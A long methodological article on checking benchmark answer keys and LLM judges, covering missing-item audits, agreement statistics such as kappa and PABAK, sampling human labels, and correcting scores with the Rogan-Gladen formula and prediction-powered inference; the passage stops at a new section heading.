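Reviewers find it easier to remove a wrong item than to notice a missing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by giving language models draft lists of words that share a meaning. They added two wrong words to some lists and removed two correct words from others. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A model with 72 billion parameters restored 38%, but it also added an average of more than five unsupported words to each list that was already complete.

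A reviewer can check each word on a list but must think of a missing word before checking it. Showing the reviewer every candidate did not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a set of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a draft list of the words that fit. The model restored 64% of the missing words but also proposed additions to 54% of complete lists, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

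When a rule determines the set, it is safer to compute the answer key with a program. Three small models, given the rule and asked to write it as a short program, produced sets with an F1 of at least 0.98, compared with 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words directly. The library's designers could likewise use a program to compare the system's settings before and after the change.

Many sets have no such rule. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, adapted 423 search questions to a fixed collection of documents and set standards for calling an answer complete. The best evidence is a document that lists every member or states how many there are, or a fixed range of candidates that someone has checked one by one. Without either, one agent searches for missing members, another checks its evidence and a person reviews the result. *CMASS* describes completeness established by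 search as a best-effort judgment rather than proof.

Missing members can also be found in the answers of the systems under test. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) noticed that some answers marked as extras were correct and that some reference answers lacked support. They pooled the original reference answers with answers from models and judged each candidate again. Pooling can't find a member that every system missed, and a system that contributed no candidates may still lose credit for correct answers.

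### Comparing the remedies

**Independent second annotation** checks every question, not only those that models have trouble with. For *ListQA*, a second person reviewed each question and answer, and the team discarded 10% of them. A later audit still found errors in 1.7% of the answer keys. Both checks relied on the source Wikipedia tables, so they could not detect members missing from those tables. Having the second person build the list from scratch, preferably from another source, would expose more omissions but take more work.

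**Audits of confident disagreements** take less expert time because they direct experts to the most suspicious keys. However, agreement among models doesn't prove that a key is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), the models all rejected the key on 8.9% of questions in MMStar, an image benchmark. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

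*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a fairer way to run such an audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 answer keys for medical questions without knowing how any model had answered. The sample mixed disputed and unsolved questions with 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly. On 94 of the unsolved questions, at least eight models had given the same answer, which differed from the key, and the audit upheld an objection to the key on 59 of these questions. Removing all 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the ranking.

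An audit also needs to sample reference answers that nobody has questioned. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical model of test answers to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. For *RealCompanion* (2026), people read 119 items that an auditing model had not flagged and found no faulty references, which suggests that at most roughly 2.5% of unflagged items have faulty references.

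**Automated benchmark audits** can check for defects before anyone runs a model on the benchmark. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software setup. They tested this on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 issues.

| Auditing model | Issues matched exactly | Matched at least partly | Findings reported |
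|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.2% | 79.2% | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 87.5% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 45.8% | 95.8% | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.5% | 58.3% | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 58.3% | 58 |
| All five combined | 83.3% | 95.8% | 383 |

The five audits together cost less than $15. They produced 383 findings, including duplicates, which people then had to sort. The recall figures cover only problems the experts had found, and the study doesn't measure what share of all the findings were real defects. Some findings were problems the experts had missed. In one task, for example, all five models flagged that the reference solution dropped two samples without instruction. Such an audit is good at finding contradictions between files, but it may not find a missing list member if every file omits it.

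**Accepting several reference answers** helps when experts agree that more than one answer is defensible. For sets, the key can mark an item as optional. Suppose the library's engineer reworded rule 7 without changing its effect, and the question doesn't say whether that counts as a change. If rule 7 is optional, the grader ignores it, and both {2, 5, 9} and {2, 5, 7, 9} get full marks. An optional item needs the same evidence as any other item in the key, because each one added by mistake lets a wrong answer pass.

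## Checking a grader against human labels

A judge can misapply a correct answer key. To find out how often this happens, people grade a sample of the answers the judge graded and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Published checks often reduce this comparison to one percentage, which can hide a serious fault.

### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose a person and a judge grade the same 100 items from answers to the library question.

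| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Person rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

If the person's verdicts are correct, these counts give four statistics:

- **Percent agreement** is the share of items that get the same verdict from both, here 90%.
- **The false-accept rate** is the share of wrong items that the judge accepts, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
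- **The false-reject rate** is the share of right items that the judge rejects, here 2 of 90, or 2.2%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o stands for percent agreement, and p_e for the share of items on which the two would agree by luck alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

The person accepts 90% of the items and the judge 96%. If each accepted items at random at those rates, both would accept 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of them and both would reject 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%. That makes p_e 0.868, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24.

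The 90% agreement looks good only because most of the items are right. A program that accepted everything would also agree with the person 90% of the time, and its kappa would be 0. The judge is barely better, since it rejects only two of the ten wrong items.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. This judge accepts 96% of items when 90% are right, so it inflates the average score by six points. If it made five false accepts and five false rejects instead, agreement would still be 90%, but the average score would be correct.

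### When nearly all the labels are the same

A low kappa doesn't always mean a bad judge, because kappa also depends on the share of items that are right. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong items and rejects 5% of right ones, its kappa changes with that share even when those error rates stay the same.

| Items that are right | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
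| 98% | 94.9% | 0.40 |

The judge is equally good in every row. When nearly all items are right, chance agreement is close to 1, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, so a few mistakes by the judge lower kappa sharply. This makes kappas from two benchmarks hard to compare unless their shares of right answers are similar.

In the extreme case, where every human label is the same, kappa can't measure how good a judge is. RewardBench's standard loading script for LLM judges puts the better answer first in every pair, so the human label is always "first". Norman and colleagues explain that every judge then gets a kappa of 0, however good it is. After they randomised the positions, the kappas of their 21 judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

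*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. It reports raw agreement (p_o), PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two possible verdicts, PABAK assumes that chance agreement is one half, so it equals 2p_o − 1. In Gwet's AC1, chance agreement falls as the labels become more one-sided.

These coefficients have the opposite weakness. For the 100 library items, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89, even though the judge misses eight of the ten wrong items. Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled verdicts, is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. Publishing the four counts is safer, because readers can use them to calculate any of these figures and both error rates.

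### Choosing which items to label

A simple random sample of a strong model's answers contains few wrong items, so it gives only a rough estimate of the false-accept rate. If the judge accepts eight of ten wrong items, for example, the 95% interval for that rate is about 49% to 94%. Sampling separately from the items the judge accepted and those it rejected usually yields more wrong items.

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) used such a sample. The benchmark tests whether a model can predict the next change a user will request to a piece of code or writing. A judge splits the real request into separate requirements, and a prediction matches only if it satisfies all of them. Kikuta drew 50 cases the judge had marked as matches and 50 it had not, spread evenly over eight models. A person labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 93 of the 100 (kappa 0.86).

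The person confirmed 46 of the judge's 50 matches and 47 of its 50 non-matches. Without reweighting, these counts give a false-accept rate of 8% (4 of 51) and a false-reject rate of 6% (3 of 49). But half of the sampled cases are matches, compared with only about a quarter of cases in the full test, averaged over the eight models, so each rejected case in the sample represents about three times as many cases as an accepted one.

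With that weighting, the false-accept rate falls to about 3% and the false-reject rate rises to about 16%. The judge looked slightly lenient in the raw sample, but after weighting it misses real matches more often than it accepts false ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven disagreements. Anyone who samples by verdict should record how many cases each group represents, because the error rates can't be recovered without those numbers.

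The sample also needs to cover every model under test, since a judge may be more lenient towards some than others. It should include hard and easy questions and each type of answer. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) shows how much the type of answer can matter. The benchmark tests whether models can understand and invent new Korean words, and the paper compares the judges' verdicts with one person's.

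| What the judge decides | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a definition is exactly right, partly right or wrong | 150 | 81.3% | 0.72 |
| The same, with "partly right" and "wrong" merged | 150 | 89.3% | 0.77 |
| Whether a group of models invented the same word as real speakers, or nearly the same | 60 | 98% | 0.88 |

Definitions were harder to grade than single words, even with only two possible verdicts. A benchmark that combined both kinds of answer would report an average that didn't reflect grading accuracy on either kind. Similarly, for the library, the judge's accuracy on rule numbers is weak evidence of its accuracy on explanations.

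Test cases with known answers can be too easy. The definition judge got 96% to 97% right on 566 such cases, most of which were controls, but 89.3% on real answers when choosing between the same two verdicts. Made-up cases can reveal crude faults, such as accepting an empty answer, but they can't replace a sample of real answers.

Disagreement between a judge's repeated runs can show which verdicts to check. Kikuta's judge voted three times on each case. The person agreed with 91 of the 96 unanimous verdicts (95%) but with only two of the four split ones. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a person could check every split vote, because they occurred in only 3.7% of cases, or about 42 of the 1,136 test cases for each model.

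#### How many items

Precision depends on the number of correct and wrong answers separately, so 1,000 labels with only 20 wrong answers give a poor estimate of the false-accept rate. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. If the true rate is about 10%, the 95% margin is roughly eight percentage points with 50 wrong answers, four with 200 and two with 800.

A judge that accepts none of n wrong answers may still have a nonzero false-accept rate, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 2% takes about 150 wrong answers with no false accepts.

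These items can't be ones the developers used to improve the judge's prompt, because a prompt revised until it handles 50 particular cases will do better on those cases than on new ones.

### Who labels, and what they can see

Labellers need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because a plausible explanation from the judge could sway them. They also shouldn't see which model wrote the answer. At least two people should grade some of the same items independently, since otherwise nobody can tell a judge's mistake from a labeller's. The studies by Kikuta and by Kim and colleagues each compared judges with only one person, so some of the disagreements in both may be the person's errors.

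In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) trained their labellers first. After working through examples with agreed answers, candidates had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks. Three people then graded each of 1,994 answers as right, partly right or wrong.

Labelling every answer several times isn't always necessary. In *Judging the Judges* (which shares its title with Soumik's later study), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had three people grade 1,200 answers to trivia questions. On average, each person agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, so the researchers used one person per answer for the rest. This saves money on clear-cut tasks, but it would be a poor choice for explanations on which careful people disagree.

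Agreement between human labellers has to be measured before they discuss their labels. They can then go through their disagreements and record which ones they settled and why. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 599 logical formulas translated from ordinary sentences such as "The drone can guarantee that it will return to base sooner or later".

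The experts agreed on 99.5% of the translations, with a kappa of 0.99. They discussed the other three and agreed that two were correct. Aruta and colleagues left out the third, which remained unresolved. One exclusion in 599 makes no practical difference, unlike the 32 disputed answers missing from the *FLAWS* check.

Giving labellers the judge's own criteria, as in the *ListQA* check, doesn't test whether those criteria are right. Kikuta instead asked the labeller whether the predicted request would get the same edit as the real request, which is what a user would care about. A study of the library judge could likewise ask labellers whether a librarian who read only the model's explanation would apply the new rule correctly.

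The report should give the judge's model and exact prompt, the sampling method, the four counts for each model and type of answer, and the agreement between human labelers before discussion. It should also list every exclusion, because dropping the hardest cases raises all the other figures.

### From single items to whole answers

A judge that is accurate on individual items can still be unreliable on whole answers. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct items and its errors are independent, exact set match will fail about 18% of perfect ten-item answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 45% of perfect 30-item answers.

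False rejects may cluster, for example because the judge tends to reject one model's phrasing. The same number of mistakes would then spoil fewer answers. Labeling complete answers as well as individual items would show whether this happens. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did this for *ListQA*, comparing the judge with human labelers on both the verdict for each item and the resulting F1 for each answer. *AblationBench*'s JudgeEval also consists of whole plans.

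Clustering also reduces the effective sample size. If each answer contributes m items and errors in the same answer have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is roughly the number of items divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten items per answer and a correlation of 0.2, 300 items from 30 answers provide about as much information as 107 independent items. A margin of error that treats all 300 as independent would be too narrow.

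A lenient judge passes answers with one mistake more often than answers with several, so its false-accept rate for whole answers depends on how many mistakes the models tend to make. A rate measured on weak models therefore won't apply to strong ones.

#### When each label is itself a set

When graders can assign several labels to one case, two graders can partly agree. In *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?* (Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues, 2026), two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified edits that coding agents had made to speed up programs. Each model could give a block of changed code any of 18 labels, such as a changed name, data type or order of execution.

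The two models gave identical sets of labels for 607 of the 1,254 blocks in the final data, or 48.4%. For the other 647, the sets overlapped and the study kept only the shared labels. It discarded every block on which the models had no label in common, so the 48.4% overstates how often they agreed. If it discarded 250 blocks, for example, the models gave identical sets for about 40% of all blocks.

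Keeping only shared labels makes each remaining label more trustworthy but loses correct ones that only one model assigned, so Dovhoshliubnyi and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right. On a sample of 40 blocks, the classification was fully correct for 67.5% and partly correct for 22.5%. With so few blocks, the true rate of fully correct classifications could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%. The researchers also revised the prompt over six rounds of testing on samples of this kind, which may have made the result look better than it would on new code.

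Requiring identical label sets is a strict test of agreement because, like exact-match scoring, it gives no credit for partial overlap. A more lenient measure is the average Jaccard index across the pairs of label sets, corrected for chance. Suppose two graders label three code changes as follows.

| Change | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | {name} | {name} | 1 |
| Second | {name, type} | {name} | 0.5 |
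| Third | {order} | {order} | 1 |

The average Jaccard index is 0.83. Comparing each of Grader 1's three sets with each of Grader 2's, regardless of which change they describe, gives an estimate of chance agreement. The nine comparisons average 0.44. The corrected agreement is (0.83 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.70, which is a form of weighted kappa. Jaccard treats a missing label and an extra one alike, so a study should also report agreement on each label separately. Otherwise readers could miss that one grader never uses a particular label.

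### Checking against a rule where one exists

Human labels are expensive, but a program can check some answers just as well as a person can. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) makes use of this with a benchmark of Korean university entrance problems in mathematics. GPT-5 grades every answer, because some are fractions or expressions that can take several forms. But 227 of the 339 problems tested have whole-number answers, which a program can compare exactly once it has found the final answer in the response.

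The program found a final answer in 70,431 of the 95,072 responses to these problems, and it agreed with the judge on 99.31% of those answers. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that the program rejected, and in the other 132 the program accepted an answer that the judge rejected.

Most of the disagreements behind this apparent slight leniency seem to be errors by the program. When the response clearly marked its answer or contained only the answer, the two grades differed in only 20 of 44,982 cases. The other 463 disagreements came from responses in which the program had to guess which number was the answer, and it sometimes picked one from the middle of the working.

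A check of this size can detect errors far too rare to show up in 100 human labels. It can also show whether the judge treats two groups of answers differently. On the clearly marked answers, agreement was 99.96% with extended reasoning and 99.95% without it, so differences in grading can't explain the large gains that Park and colleagues found when models reasoned at length.

The check doesn't cover the fractions and expressions, which are the reason for using a judge. It also leaves out the quarter of whole-number responses in which the program found no answer, and these may be the messiest. In the library benchmark, a rule could check the judge's verdicts on rule numbers in the same way, so the human labels could be reserved for the explanations.

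### What large comparisons of judges found

In a 2024 study, Thakur and colleagues gave an early warning against relying on percent agreement. They tested eleven language models and two string rules as graders of nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Even some mediocre judges agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but Scott's pi showed clear differences between judges. Llama-3 8B, for example, had a pi of only 0.59. They used Cohen's kappa in an earlier version but switched to pi because of theoretical objections to kappa.

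They report that a judge with over 90% agreement could still score a model more than 10 points away from the human score. On any one set of answers, the gap can't exceed the share of disagreements, so these larger gaps presumably come from models on which the judge did worse than its average. A judge's overall agreement therefore doesn't limit its error on a particular model.

A judge can also score answers poorly but rank models well. A simple rule that checked whether the reference appeared in the answer had a pi of only 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated 0.99 with the human ranking. The models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so some were easy to tell apart. The judges are now very old, but this difference between scoring and ranking doesn't depend on their age.

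#### Human agreement as the bar

Han and colleagues tested whether 54 judges agree with people as well as people agree with one another. The average kappa between pairs of human labellers was 0.801. The judges first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of them did.

Correlation isn't enough on its own because it ignores constant errors. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The second test therefore takes the judge's average kappa with the three people, subtracts the average kappa among the people and divides by the standard deviation of the human kappas. A result between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and a result above 1 counts as "super-consistent". Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

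This bar adjusts to the difficulty of the task, unlike a fixed number. But the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, so replacing one labeller could change which judges pass. The published results also fit a human average of about 0.78 better than 0.801, since a judge with a kappa of 0.780 is listed almost exactly at the average. Only five of the 27 judges that passed have a kappa of at least 0.801.

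Even a judge that meets the threshold may not be a good replacement for a person. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out when their scores are averaged, while a single judge repeats the same kinds of mistakes across answers. Two graders with the same kappa can therefore distort a benchmark's scores by very different amounts.

#### Results from one benchmark may not carry over

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. These judges chose the better of two answers rather than matching an answer to a reference. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, agreement was 84.9% and kappa was 0.51.

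They attribute the whole gap to chance agreement, but correcting for chance would produce a much smaller gap. MT-Bench has three verdicts, including a tie, and they assume chance agreement is about one third. At that rate, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, but kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may come from grading different sets of pairs. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averages only 10 points. Raw agreement can mislead, but probably by less than 34 to 41 points.

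The finding that rankings change is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences there can move a judge several places. But Llama's drop is too large to explain that way, because its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28 and the best judge's was 0.88.

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone uses a judge:

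1. Report kappa or a similar coefficient next to raw agreement.
2. Swap the order of the answers and measure how far the verdicts favour one position.
3. Grade everything at least three times.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeated verdicts are very consistent, confirm that position bias is low before calling the judge reliable.

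The five checks don't include the false-accept and false-reject rates, which are the most useful figures when the judge has a reference answer.

### An audit that found judges too strict

Aruta and colleagues used their experts' labels to compare six judges, and the results changed how they scored their benchmark.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
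| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected too many correct translations. Both rejected 1,167 translations that Llama accepted, and they never both accepted one that Llama rejected. Among the cases the experts had labelled, they agreed with Llama 160 times and with the two GPT models 26 times. In most of the rejected translations, the only change was in naming, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged". The judges were instructed in the prompt to accept such names if they came from the original sentence.

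Aruta and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, so all six judges would probably agree with the experts more often on ordinary cases. They also left out translations identical to the reference, which a program had already accepted. This is good practice, because such easy cases would have raised every judge's agreement with the experts without testing how well it grades.

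The choice of judge had a large effect on the scores. GPT-5.4's translations scored 0.856 when Llama judged them and 0.634 when GPT-5.4 did. The choice also affected the main comparison, between GPT-5.4 and a much smaller model trained for the task. With Llama as the judge, the two were level. On the average of all six judges, the small model led by five points, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers needed the experts' labels to know which result to believe.

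Strictness does more harm when an answer is a set. Some sentences in the benchmark have two valid readings, and a model has to give a formula for each. A strict judge fails the whole answer if either formula contains even one renamed term. Aruta and colleagues found that this was the main reason GPT-5.4's and GPT-4.1's scores on these sentences fell sharply under the strictest judges.

They conclude that models that are better at translating are worse at judging. Six judges on one task provide little evidence for that, and Gemma-2-27B, an older and weaker model, was also among the worst judges. The audit does show that a newer and more capable model isn't automatically a better judge.

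### Is there a passing mark?

Researchers often describe kappas with a scale from 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions and don't depend on the task. Llama's 0.59 on the logical formulas counts as moderate, but the experts reached 0.99, so the judge has a lot of room to improve. If experts agreed only at 0.60, a kappa of 0.59 would be about as good as anyone could expect.

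A judge with a low kappa can still be good enough for its task. Kikuta used a language model to select real edit requests for the benchmark, and the model's kappa with a human labeller was only 0.41. In most of the disagreements, the model had rejected a request that the person considered valid. This hardly mattered for filtering, because there were plenty of requests to choose from and the person approved 93 of the 100 that the model had accepted. The same errors would be a serious problem in a judge that scored answers, because it would fail many correct ones.

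No single value of kappa or agreement can therefore be justified as a general passing mark. Agreement between people is a better standard than a fixed number because it reflects how hard the task is, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Researchers should base the requirement on the decision the scores will support and set it before they see the results.

If the aim is to rank models, the judge can be somewhat strict or lenient as long as this affects the models' scores about equally. When two models are three points apart, a judge that inflates one score by six points and the other by two could reverse their order, even with agreement above 90% on both. The validation needs enough human labels for each model's answers to rule out such a difference. If the aim is to show that a model finds every change to a safety-critical system, the false-accept rate on whole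 answers matters most, and the upper end of its interval must be low enough for that use.

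## Correcting scores for grader error and rechecking after a change

Once human labels show how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, a short formula can correct a model's score. The correction is valid only for the judge, prompt and graded model used to measure those error rates, and benchmark teams often change all three.

### The correction for a binary judge

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, or 1 minus its false-reject rate. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or 1 minus its false-accept rate. If a share θ of a model's answers is right, the judge accepts most of those and a few of the wrong ones:

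observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

| | Model A | Model B |
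|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 60% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Calculation | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.37 / 0.70 |
| Corrected rate | 56% | 53% |

Model B is about three points worse than Model A, but it scores two points higher because the judge accepts 25% of B's wrong answers and only 15% of A's. B's mistakes may be more plausible. Correcting both scores with A's error rates would still leave B ahead, 59% to 56%.

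The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by a small J magnifies errors in the numerator. At a J of 0.2, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

### What the correction does to the margin of error

The error rates come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. Suppose the judge grades n answers, and people label m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones. With p for the observed rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

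[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers. The pilot's error rates determine how to divide the remaining labels between right and wrong answers. Wrong answers get more labels if the judge accepts few answers overall, or if its false-accept rate is higher than its false-reject rate. The published interval should account for uncertainty in both the score and the error rates.

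In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the judge accepts 30% of answers and has a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected rate is exactly 0 and the half of the interval below 0 is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50% of answers, the variance formula implies that 200 labels would give an interval 21 points wide, and that narrowing it to under ten points would take almost 900 labels.

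Human labels may be more useful on their own than combined with a judge's scores. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than this correction did with any of seven judges.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two kinds of data. It subtracts the human average from the judge's average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity.

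Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 900 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, drawn at random, it accepts 62 and people accept 57. The judge's acceptance rate is five percentage points too high on the labelled answers, so subtracting five points from 60% gives an estimate of 55%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average, 57%, and adjusts it by a fraction of the gap between the judge's two averages. With a fraction of 0.75, the estimate is 57 + 0.75 × (60 − 62) = 55.5%. PPI++ estimates the fraction from the data, and it is close to 0 for a useless judge, so such a judge does little harm to the estimate.

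*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples. The table applies the published variance formulas to model A, with 100 of 1,000 answers labelled.

| Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±9.7 points |
| Correction formula | ±8.1 points |
| PPI | ±6.8 points |
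| PPI++ | ±6.2 points |

The raw judge score has a margin of ±3.0 points but is almost four points too high. Even with PPI++ and 100 labels for each model, the gap between A and B would have a margin of about ±9.5 points if the two samples were independent. Showing that A is better than B would take many more labels.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

PPI needs labelled answers from the model it is scoring. The correction formula can save money by using one set of labels for several models, but this works only if the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers.

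Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows each method's estimate of that lead, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
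| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison much worse. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. With a second judge, PPI++ gave nearly the same estimate, +13.7. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is this poor, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions may explain both estimates.

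Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates also failed on mathematics, where the judge's J didn't differ clearly between the models. The models were almost tied, but the corrected scores put Qwen 8.9 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or the difference is large.

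### A procedure for small studies

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a full procedure based on simulations:

1. Use a judge only if there are too many answers to grade by hand and people agree well on the grades.
2. Tune the judge's prompt on items that won't be used for the correction.
3. Choose the items for human labelling at random. To compare models on the same questions, label the same questions for every model.
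4. Collect at least 30 labels per model, and never apply PPI to fewer than 15.
5. Calculate the squared correlation between human and judge scores. At 0.4, the judge makes the human labels worth about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2, it isn't worth using.
6. Correct the scores, however good the agreement looks.
7. Report the judge's exact version and prompt, the sampling method, the agreement, the correction and the effective sample size.

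The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. With L labels among N answers and a squared correlation of ρ², it is L / (1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)). For model A, ρ² is 0.66, so 100 labels with the judge give the same precision as about 244 without it.

The sixth step is needed because high agreement doesn't prevent false findings. In one simulation with a strongly biased judge, kappa was 0.81, yet tests on the raw scores found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time instead of the expected 5%. If a judge slightly favors one model, grading more answers only makes the false gap look more certain.

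Thirty labels are enough for the method to work, but Model A's margin would still be about ±11 points, which is too wide for close comparisons. Choosing more items to label after seeing the first results is also a problem, because most of these methods assume a fixed sampling plan, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

### Correcting exact set match and F1

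Exact set match gives each answer a single yes-or-no verdict, so the correction formula applies if people measure sensitivity and specificity on whole answers. Using one model's error rates for another is especially risky here.

In the earlier example of two models that always named the right three rules, the lenient judge passed 23% of model A's imperfect answers but only 9% of model B's. Correcting the judge's scores of 54% for A and 50% for B with each model's own error rates recovers the true scores of 40% and 45%. Using A's error rates for both gives 40% and 35%, which still wrongly ranks A above B and widens the gap from 4 points to 5.

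The formula can also correct an F1 score pooled over all questions. Suppose a model submits 320 items, the reference sets contain 300, and the judge accepts 240 items, each matched to a different reference item. The raw F1 is 2 × 240 / 620 = 0.77. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70 on single items, the corrected share of submitted items that are right is 66%, or about 212, and F1 falls to 0.68.

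An average of separate F1 scores is harder to correct this way, because one wrong verdict changes a short list's score more than a long one's. PPI avoids this problem. People label every item in a random sample of answers, and a program calculates each answer's F1 twice, once from their verdicts and once from the judge's. The average difference between the two scores is the correction. On *ListQA*, this correction would add 0.028 to Claude Opus 4.7's F1 and 0.014 to Qwen 3.5's.

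The sample size is then the number of labelled answers, not the number of items. *ListQA*'s judge and human F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965, so labelling 200 of its 9,045 answers and using the judge would give an estimate about as precise as labelling 2,200 answers without a judge. A judge of free-text explanations would probably help less.

When there are more than two verdicts, such as right, partly right and wrong, Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict to answers in each true category. Each category then needs enough labelled examples, which are hard to collect if few answers are partly right.

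### When the graded model changes

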